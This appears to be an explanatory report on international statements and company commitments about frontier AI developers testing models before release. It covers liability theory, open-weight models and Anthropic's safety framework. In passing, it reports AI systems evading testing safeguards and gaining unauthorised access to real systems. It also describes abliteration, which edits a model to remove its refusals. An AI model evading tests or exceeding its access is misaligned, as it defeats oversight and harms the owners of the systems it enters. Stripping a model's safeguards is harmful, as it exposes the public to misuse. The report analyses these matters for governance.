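# Developer Responsibility for Testing Frontier AI Before Release: What International Statements Ask of Companies

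## The statements, who signed them and what force they have

Since October 2023, governments and artificial intelligence companies have issued about a dozen international statements that bear on the safety of the most capable AI models. Many share the idea that the company building such a model should test it for serious dangers before releasing it to the public, and should deal with what it finds. The statements came out of AI summits, meetings of the G7 group of rich democracies, an appeal by heads of government and, most recently, talks that began with a meeting the British king convened. None of them is a law, but lawmakers in some places have since imposed similar duties by statute, and companies still cite the statements as evidence of what they have promised.

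### Terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company sets by training the program on data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments agreed on roughly that definition at the first AI summit, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers models that can match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They also included some narrow systems that could cause harm. Because the definition is relative, a model that counted as frontier in 2023 may no longer count three years later. The definition also leaves open who decides which models qualify.

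The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. If a bank uses OpenAI's model in its customer helpline, official texts usually call the bank a "deployer" rather than a developer.

Release, which most official texts call "deployment", means making a model available outside the company. A developer can release a model as a service, keeping the weights on its own computers, or publish the weights for download, which makes it an open-weight model. A developer cannot take back an open-weight model, so testing can affect the decision to release it only if it happens beforehand. Companies also use new models internally, often well before release, so a test "before release" may still come after months of use by the company's own staff.

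An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask the model questions about handling dangerous viruses, or see whether it can break into a simulated computer network. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully. A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring how customers use it, or protecting its weights from theft.

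### The texts and their legal status

| Date | Statement | Host | Who agreed to it | Who speaks, and about whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7, under Japan | G7 countries and the EU | States, to organisations building advanced AI | Voluntary guidance |
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | UK | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | States, about themselves and developers | Political declaration |
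| 2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley session statement on safety testing | UK | No signatures; 10 countries, the EU and leading companies took part | States and companies, about both | Chair's summary |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korea | 16 companies, later 20 | Companies, about themselves | Voluntary commitments |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | UK and South Korea | 27 countries and the EU | States, about themselves and developers | Political declaration |
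| Feb 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | France | About 60 countries and international bodies | States, about AI policy in general | Political declaration |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | India | Nearly 90 countries and international bodies | States, about AI policy in general | Political declaration |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi company commitments | India | Indian and foreign AI companies | Companies, about themselves | Voluntary commitments |
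| June 2026 | G7 Evian statement | France | G7 governments | States | Political statement |
| 21 Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission's president | States, to companies, governments and UN members | Political appeal |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | France | 6 to 9 countries and 9 or 10 companies, depending on the list | States and companies, about both | Political declaration with voluntary commitments |
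| 4 Dec 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, UK | No announced signatories; companies took part in the drafting | A foundation, to anyone building or using AI | Statement of values |

None of these texts is a treaty, which could bind states, or a statute, which could bind companies. A government that signs a political declaration, or a company that signs a list of voluntary commitments, takes on no duty by signing that a court could enforce. A signatory that ignores its promise mainly risks embarrassment.

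How much embarrassment a company faces for ignoring a statement depends on whether outsiders can tell, which is much easier with the Seoul statement than with the Bletchley one. In Seoul, companies undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which severe risks they test for and what they do when they find them. Anyone could check on that date whether a company's framework existed. At Bletchley, governments only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, and it is hard to say what would count as ignoring that encouragement.

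### Who is promising what

Most of these texts are statements by governments about companies that did not sign them. The widest-ranging example is the Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China joined. The governments affirmed that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but the declaration contains no promise from any developer.

The G7's code, released on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, is far more detailed (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*). The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eleven actions, from testing and security to watermarks on AI-generated content. The G7 governments "call on" organisations to follow these while the governments work on more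 lasting regulation. In several places the code says that organisations "commit" to an action, such as paying attention to a list of risks that runs from biological weapons to self-copying models, although no organisation had signed it. Organisations may endorse the code, and those that do can reasonably be held to these commitments, which otherwise only describe what the G7 would like organisations to do.

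In part of their statement, the ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 recognised a growing role for governments in getting outsiders to evaluate frontier models, and planned to work with companies to define the level at which a risk becomes severe. The statement appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), together with a shorter declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU. China, which attended the Bletchley summit, is not among the countries listed in the ministers' statement.

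A day earlier, companies had made promises in their own name. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen of them:

- from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from elsewhere: Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai

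Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed in Seoul although China's government did not join the ministers' statement. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, were joining, bringing the total to twenty companies.

These Frontier AI Safety Commitments are still the most demanding text that a broad group of developers has signed. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), the companies agreed to assess risks before release, to set limits beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and, in extreme cases, not to build or release a model. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. This clause is sensible for a young field, but it also allows a company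 to loosen its framework without breaking the commitments.

States and companies have made statements together twice. The first followed a closed session at Bletchley hosted by the UK government, which published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). Leaders of ten countries and the EU met with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests, and that governments should ensure outsiders test the models too. China did not take part. The British chair wrote the summary and nobody signed it, so it records a shared view, which is weaker than a pledge. Both states and companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026.

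### How safety fell off the agenda and came back

The summits' names and statements suggest a shift away from a focus on safety. Bletchley hosted the "AI Safety Summit". In Seoul, governments treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as three related goals. Paris hosted the "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and its statement dealt mainly with wider access to AI, jobs and sustainability. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. India hosted the "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. The United States and China both signed that summit's declaration, which was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

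The company commitments from New Delhi show the change most clearly. Companies that had promised in Seoul to set limits on catastrophic risk promised nothing further about it in New Delhi. Companies made two pledges there. One was to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and skills. The other was to improve evaluations across languages and cultures, particularly for users in poorer countries. Both are worth having, and multilingual testing has some bearing on safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

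Official attention returned in the second half of 2026. The Paris Call lists a G7 meeting on AI at Evian and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September among the efforts its signatories are building on. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models came out two days before the Security Council meeting. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated it (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

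In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders gave two reasons for their appeal: AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and scientists and executives were warning that development could outrun the ability to manage it. The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution. Because the statement is an appeal, it cannot make any of these measures mandatory.

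The Dumfries House Principles came last and are the softest of the autumn texts. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that runs private discussions on international affairs, developed the text with them afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarises the result:

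- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- It must serve people and the environment.
- Caution at the frontier is common sense.
- Whoever holds power over AI should have to answer for it.
- For the highest-stakes uses, accountability must rest with people.
- The principles apply to physical systems as well as digital ones.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly.
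- It can and should create more fulfilling work.
- It can and should widen access to education.

That summary does not mention testing, though caution at the frontier and safety by design both seem to require it. In the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), testing comes up in a comment by John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, on what engineers would need to do to put the principles into practice. The foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. It lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose people contributed, but does not describe any of them as a signatory. OpenAI's George Osborne "welcomed" the principles, which commits OpenAI to very little.

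### Who is missing

The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, joined neither the September Call nor the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, also listed the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent from the September Call the day after its launch. Stanciuc counted 21 countries, while the Finnish list had 20. The Call remains open to other leaders, so the number may have grown.

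France later hosted the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google's absence seems less likely than Meta's to reflect a general refusal to engage, since people from Google DeepMind helped with the Dumfries House text.

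The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of the Paris signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Sakana AI and Domyn). It also lists four civil society organisations, including LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, leaves out Sakana AI and has no civil society list.

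The three extra states probably signed late, since the declaration is still open to new endorsements and being updated, according to the Canadian page. It is less clear why Sakana AI disappeared from the list; it may have withdrawn or been left off by mistake. Six states and nine companies appear on both lists, and the United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither.

The wording also differs slightly between versions. In the Dutch text, the signatories speak of urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's own version, lists the same four items. The Canadian version omits verification, perhaps because Ottawa posted an earlier draft. The omission matters because verification would mean someone checking that the other three had happened.

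The list of ten companies may also suggest broader coverage than it provides. Only five of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the Chinese developers signed, nor did Amazon, Google, Meta or xAI. Some of the new signatories are not frontier developers in the usual sense. Synthesia makes AI video, and Hugging Face is best known for its website for sharing open-weight models.

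### Reading the verbs

Diplomats choose verbs carefully because the verb determines how much a signatory has promised. "Commit", "undertake" and "will" describe a future action, while "plan" and "intend" leave the signatory room to change its mind. "Recognize", "acknowledge" and "affirm" express a belief. "Note" is weaker still. The leaders in Seoul "note" the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which does little more than mention them. Strong verbs make a broken promise easier to identify, but they do not make a political text binding.

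The commitments in the Paris Call vary in strength. In the part addressed to them, developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording allows companies that already let outsiders test their models to carry on as before, and arguably allows other companies to continue without outside testing.

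The developers' firmest promise is to put in place fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model's operations, including during training and internal use. The only limit is that the operations must be within the developer's control, which excludes open-weight models once other people have downloaded them. An outsider could in principle ask a signatory to demonstrate the mechanism.

The verb changes for open-weight models, where developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards, for example through abliteration, which edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. Developers also acknowledge the importance of addressing that risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight development, but the text doesn't commit them to any action. A signatory could publish a model with no protection against abliteration and still be in line with the text. The presence of Mistral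 and Hugging Face, whose businesses rely on open weights, may help explain the mild wording.

The Paris Call treats internal testing similarly. Developers "recognize the importance" of internal governance that "must mandate" continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and rigorous red-teaming. The "must" describes the governance whose importance they recognise, so it does not itself oblige them to do these things. They commit to "working on" a clear governance structure, with no date for having one. Developers do not explicitly promise anywhere in the Paris Call to test a model before releasing it. Government leaders asked for such testing in the September Call, which no company signed.

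Two sentences are addressed to all signatories. In the first, they agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which presupposes that they carry some out. In the second, they commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This second commitment is strong, but it only has force where such standards exist. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, has not joined the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported, and the complaint seems fair for any country without standards of its own. The signatories also set no common risk limits.

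Governments set no stricter terms for themselves than for companies. They commit to provide secure channels for whistleblowers, which is specific enough to check, but they only "recognize the need" for clearer law on who should pay for large-scale damage. All the signatories together recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help them warn one another about serious incidents.

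## Why developers are held especially responsible

### From "particularly strong" to "based on their role"

At Bletchley, governments agreed that everyone has a role in making AI safe, but said frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility". They gave no argument for this in the text the UK government published, beyond remarking that some of these systems are unusually powerful and potentially harmful.

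At the next day's session on testing, which companies also attended, participants divided responsibility more evenly. According to the chair's summary, also from the UK government, they called safety "a shared responsibility", particularly between those who develop a model and those who deploy it. Three years later, the signatories of the Paris Call affirmed that all actors are responsible and accountable "based on their role in this ecosystem" (version from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

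| Text | Developers | Deployers and users | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Ensure safety, with a "particularly strong responsibility" | No separate duties | Write policies that match the risks; build up public expertise in testing |
| Bletchley session statement, 2023 | Devise and carry out tests; find technical fixes | Use the models safely | Set the overall framework; see that outsiders test models too |
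| Paris Call, 2026 | Disclose capabilities and known risks; support outside evaluation where appropriate; build ways to shut models down | No separate duties | Clarify who is legally responsible for large-scale damage; protect whistleblowers |

The Paris signatories no longer rank developers above everyone else, but they describe the developers' part more specifically than the declaration did. Companies accepted testing as the developer's job in 2023 but did not clearly do so in Paris, which is a bigger loss than the change in ranking. Deployers, who had a share in the session statement, have no list of their own in the Paris text. President Macron was blunter than the declaration. In a post that Stanciuc quotes, he said he had obtained commitments on three priorities, including making model developers take responsibility.

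The session statement also divides responsibility among states. The country where a developer builds a model should ensure that outsiders evaluate it before and after release, while any country where people use the model remains responsible for protecting them. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) went further and read the "particularly strong responsibility" as falling on wealthy technology companies and the governments of the countries where they are based. That is a broad reading of the declaration, but it fits the session statement well. It also makes the absence of the United States and China from the Paris Call more serious.

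### Blame, duty and liability

Calling a company responsible can mean that it has a duty, that it deserves blame, or that it must pay for harm. Suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether it can break into computer networks, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The developer had a duty to run the check, whether or not anyone later misused the model. How much blame it deserves depends on what it knew and what it could have known. Whether it must compensate the hospital depends on the liability law where the hospital sues.

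A developer that tested thoroughly and still missed the danger has done its duty and deserves little blame, but it might have to pay under strict liability, which applies even to those who took reasonable care. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) make a similar distinction in *Deviant Machines*, a study of incidents in which AI agents got into outsiders' computer systems. They ask which parties, including developers, testing partners and platforms, were in a position to prevent such incidents, and treat that separately from who deserves blame or must pay. They draw on philosophical work holding that only forward-looking responsibility can be assigned in advance.

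The international statements mostly concern the duty to act, so an argument that developers should pay for harm may give little support to the claim that they should be the ones to test.

### What developers know, control and earn

The developer knows the most about a new model. The developer's staff chose the training data, hold the weights and have seen the model fail in early trials. If whoever can most easily discover a danger should look for it, the developer should test the model before release.

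The developer's knowledge has limits, though. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a little extra training or added software can make a model much better at a task, so the best way to draw out a dangerous ability may only become clear after release. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that deployers and users know more than developers about how people use a model.

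Technical knowledge also doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made roughly this point at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes him as saying that technologists have "special knowledge about AI" but no "special wisdom about humanity". Developers' knowledge is a reason to give them a duty to find out what their models can do, but it gives them no special standing to decide that the results are good enough.

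The developer also decides when and in what form to release the model. Someone who has sole control over whether others are exposed to a risk should check that risk first, and before release there are no deployers or outside users who could check it instead. This seems to be the best argument for testing before release in particular. It doesn't depend on who could test most cheaply or who would pay if something went wrong.

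How much control a developer has after release depends on how it releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch for suspicious use, retrain the model, and cut off a customer. Ramakrishnan considers these measures imperfect but substantial, so the developer's duty continues for as long as it runs the service. If the company publishes the weights, it gives up all of these powers.

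Finally, developers profit from their models, and it seems fair that whoever gains from a risky activity should pay for the harm it causes. This is a stronger reason to make developers pay for harm than to make them test. But deployers and users gain too, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from a model that is just as dangerous. Developers also don't collect all the benefits their models bring to others, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful work. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

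### The least-cost avoider

The other common argument is that the developer can fix a fault more cheaply than anyone else. It comes from the economics of accident law, particularly *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Posner (2005) recounts in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that people who thought about accidents in economic terms had mainly asked how best to compensate victims. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that a rule about who pays also affects how people behave before an accident.

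Calabresi thought the main aim of accident law was to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The costs of running the legal system also count. This suggests placing legal responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Later writers usually call this party the least-cost avoider.

Suppose a model has a fault that will cause 30 units of harm, spread evenly over 10,000 customers, if nobody deals with it. The developer can fix it before release for 1 unit. Each customer could instead guard against it for 0.01 units, but across all customers that adds up to 100 units, a hundred times as much as the developer's fix.

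It is also the only fix worth making, because customers would together spend 100 units to avoid 30 units of harm. Each customer faces only 30 ÷ 10,000 = 0.003 units of expected harm and would have to spend 0.01 units to avoid it. If the problem were left to them, they would sensibly do nothing and the harm would happen. Putting the duty on the wrong party can therefore mean that nobody takes precautions.

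The answer depends on how many customers the fault matters to. If it matters to only 50, together they can deal with it for 0.5 units, half of what the developer would spend. At 100 customers, the two amounts are equal.

A fix can also have costs beyond the engineering work. Suppose it makes the model refuse some harmless requests, which costs each of the 10,000 customers 0.005 units. That adds 50 units, so the developer's fix now costs 51 units, more than the harm it prevents. If 200 customers are at risk, they can protect themselves for 2 units, and the developer should leave the model unchanged. *Mapping AI Policy* makes the general point that restrictions on the model itself are blunt, because the same knowledge of virology might help someone make a weapon or a vaccine.

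It can also be a mistake to look only for the one party that can reduce a harm most cheaply. Suppose the developer can reduce the harm from 30 units to 10 with a fix that costs 1 unit, and customers can then reduce it to 2 by taking simple precautions that cost 5 units in total. If only the developer acts, the total cost is 1 + 10 = 11 units. If both act, it is 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that is never held liable will tend to do too little.

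*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to identify AI developers as the least-cost avoiders. The case gets stronger as models act more independently and as the knowledge gap widens between developers and the businesses running the models. Both conditions probably hold more often now than in 2024, since companies increasingly sell models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

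The literature is less settled than that summary suggests. The summary cites work by Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, but *Mapping AI Policy* quotes them as writing that neither the developer nor the hospital is quite in position to be the cheapest avoider of harm from medical AI. Posner thought Calabresi had condemned negligence law by reasoning alone, without looking at how it worked. The same complaint applies to much of the argument about AI, which proceeds without measured costs. My reading of it would change if someone showed that deployers could catch most dangerous faults cheaply.

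### When someone else changes the model or chooses its use

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) uses the example of a parking garage that reads licence plates with AI. If a country changes the layout of its plates, the developer should supply an updated system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the garage operator is responsible for preventing the loss. If a system keeps learning from its users, the developer and deployer should be jointly liable, because either could stop someone from feeding it bad data. A business that adapts an open model for a specific purpose should be liable first, because it created the new risk.

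Customers who adapt a model seem rightly responsible for testing it when the adaptation causes the harm. A company that trains a general model to give medical advice should test the advice. But if the original model already had a dangerous ability and the customer left it in place, the customer has added nothing to the risk. Developers that let customers retrain a model through the developer's own service also keep part of the duty, because they can monitor the retraining and withdraw access.

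Dividing responsibility between a developer and those who modify its model requires a test for how much change is enough to shift responsibility. In a model bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, uses the term "substantial alteration" for a modification by someone other than the developer that materially changes, among other things, what the model can do. Lawyers could still dispute which changes count as material.

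Deployers can foresee some harms that developers can't. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2024 that a securities firm using a general-purpose model is far better placed than the model's developer to avoid breaking securities law, partly because the firm has a compliance team. The developer couldn't learn from testing before release which rules each customer must follow. But it still has a duty to tell the firm honestly about the model's weaknesses. A compliance team can't plan for a model's tendency to invent figures if nobody has mentioned it, so the Paris promise to disclose limitations and known risks is useful even where the deployer has the main duty.

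### Open weights and abliteration

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the person who removes the safeguards and the person who causes the harm may both be unknown to the developer. The Paris signatories acknowledged the risk of abliteration, which takes little effort. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that a single such edit, or a small amount of retraining, can remove a model's refusals but leave its underlying abilities.

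Arguably, the person who abliterates a model has made a new one and should be responsible for it. There is some evidence that the result is different. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and abliterated versions of two models across 10,800 decisions on a task that the originals never refused. The abliterated versions still behaved differently, with one becoming more confident and the other less. A developer's test results for the original are therefore a poor guide to the altered model.

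A developer can foresee that some users will remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this is much easier to do with open-weight models than with closed ones. Many users lack the skill or the motive, but the concern is the few who have both. A developer that tests only the version with its safeguards intact has not tested the version a determined criminal would use. The developer's duty should include testing the model with its refusals removed and basing the decision to publish on the result.

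A developer that finds a grave danger late may, for now, have no dependable remedy except to keep the model's weights private. Deleting the dangerous ability itself would help, because an attacker who removed the model's refusals would then gain little. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* tested ways of doing this on harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. A method had to work when applied after an evaluation had found a danger, survive tampering, and spare the model's other skills. None of the methods tested met all three requirements, though some other method may yet work.

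Keeping models private also has a large downside. According to Ramakrishnan, open release lets outside researchers study a model's inner workings, which they generally can't do through a company's online service, and leaves power less concentrated in a few large firms. Giving up these benefits is easily justified for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but much harder to justify for one that might write insulting emails.

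The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes the strictest rule in a separate model bill. For five years, a developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or altered version of the model. Deployers and users would be exempt from this liability. The focus on catastrophe fits the argument from control, since no one can stop the weights from spreading once they are published. The exemption is harder to defend. A business that knowingly runs an abliterated model could often avoid harm easily, and the bill would give it no reason to try, although ordinary negligence law would still apply.

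### Companies as their own judges

Making developers mainly responsible for testing seems to leave them judging their own work. Altman raised this objection at Evian, telling leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that he also called for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks.

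OpenAI still has a duty to test despite Altman's objection. A company can run the tests while someone else sets the standard and checks the results, which is close to how the participants at Bletchley divided the work. But caution is warranted when companies offer to help write the standards they will have to meet. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, advised the G7 to accept the executives' offer only if government and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

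### The advantage to large firms

Testing has high fixed costs. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires much the same experts whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a demanding testing duty burdens small developers most. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* answers a related worry about liability by citing scholars who expect the industry to end up with very few firms anyway. That reply is weak, because if the market already tends towards monopoly, there is more reason to avoid pushing it further.

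A better reply is that the statements put the special duty on frontier developers, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it. The objection is stronger against rules that also cover smaller models. *Mapping AI Policy* explains that industry concentration has mixed effects on safety. A few large firms are easier to supervise but better able to lobby against supervision. Many small firms may catch each other's mistakes, but they may also cut corners to compete.

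### Responsibility without liability

Critics can also object that a responsibility means little if those who neglect it face no consequences. Harvard's *Legal Theory* gives the example of an $80 device that would prevent a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 loss to a neighbour, an expected loss of $100. The device is worth installing, but an owner who will never have to compensate the neighbour saves $80 by leaving it out. A developer deciding whether to pay for another month of testing may be similarly tempted to skip it. Posner cites research suggesting that liability for negligence reduces accidents, partly through its effect on insurance premiums.

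Reputation and conscience can make a company careful without the threat of a lawsuit, but relying on them would be unwise when competitors are racing to release. Liability also has weaknesses. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and compensation comes too late for the victims of a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, presumably because records of a danger would help plaintiffs in court. Ramakrishnan therefore also wants regulation, with officials or neutral experts checking, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating risks properly.

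*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability among all the parties behind an AI agent's actions. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions does something similar in one narrow field. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), it assigns developers and deployers their respective shares of fault in certain discrimination cases.

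## Risk limits and the promise to stop

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul agreed to test their models, to set a limit in advance on how much risk is acceptable, and not to build or release a model that exceeds it. Companies have not promised as much in any international statement since.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The commitments on risk roughly follow the order a company would face the decisions in. The quotations are from the commitments, which the UK government published in May 2024.

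| Step | Operative words | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying" | Before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| Set thresholds | The point where severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" | Each company sets its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
| Explain the safeguards | "Articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" | No minimum standard for the safeguards |
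| Plan for risks that reach a threshold | "Set out explicit processes they intend to follow" | The company itself judges how much risk remains |
| Stop | "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Only "in the extreme", if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds |

The promise to stop uses the strongest verb, but it depends on thresholds that companies set themselves. A company will never have to stop if it sets its threshold too high for any model to reach. The text limits this freedom a little. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and choose thresholds that make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.

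A promise not to develop a model is also harder to act on than a promise not to release it, because a company has to decide whether to start training before it has a model to test. It can forecast from smaller models or pause training from time to time to run tests, but the commitments ask for assessments before and during training only "as appropriate".

### How a safety framework turns the promise into a decision

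The signatories promised to set all this out in a published safety framework. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such frameworks.

A framework names a dangerous capability, describes the evidence that a model has it, lists the safeguards the company would then need, and says who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, shows how this works for biological and chemical weapons. A model has the capability if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's staff test for this, starting with quick checks of what the model knows.

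If a model may have the capability, Anthropic applies protections it calls ASL-3. They include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, rewards for outsiders who get past the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors.

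It has turned out to be hard to show whether a model has crossed a risk limit. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says it has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in such cases.

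That is a sensible response for one company, but it does less to persuade anyone else. Anthropic admits that it had hoped reaching a threshold would give it evidence to show governments and rivals, but that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

### Limits on capability and limits on risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mainly set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. A risk threshold is based on how much harm is likely once people are using the model with its safeguards in place. The Seoul text allows companies to use either kind or combine them.

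Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model without safeguards would lead to 0.04 extra biological attacks a year, or one every 25 years. The company's risk threshold is 0.005 extra attacks a year, or one every 200 years. It may release the model if its safeguards prevent 90 per cent of the extra attacks, which leaves 0.004 a year, but not if they prevent only 80 per cent, which leaves 0.008. The model has the same abilities in both cases, so the company can use a capability threshold to determine that it needs safeguards, but not whether they are good enough.

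A risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about. But nobody knows whether a figure like 0.04 is right, because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many would fail without help, and how much the model would help them. Companies can at least test what a model can do, which probably explains why they prefer capability thresholds.

Competitors complicate both kinds of limit. Suppose five companies offer similar models with equally weak safeguards, and the five models together lead to 0.008 extra attacks a year. If one company withdrew its model, most of the dangerous users would switch to another, so each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds very little risk. All five can make this claim, called a marginal risk argument, while the total risk stays above the limit.

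The Seoul commitments concern the risks "posed by a model or system" and make no exception for what competitors do, though a company could write one into its own threshold. Anthropic has kept some controls on arguments based on what competitors do. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model's risks are significant in absolute terms.

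### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

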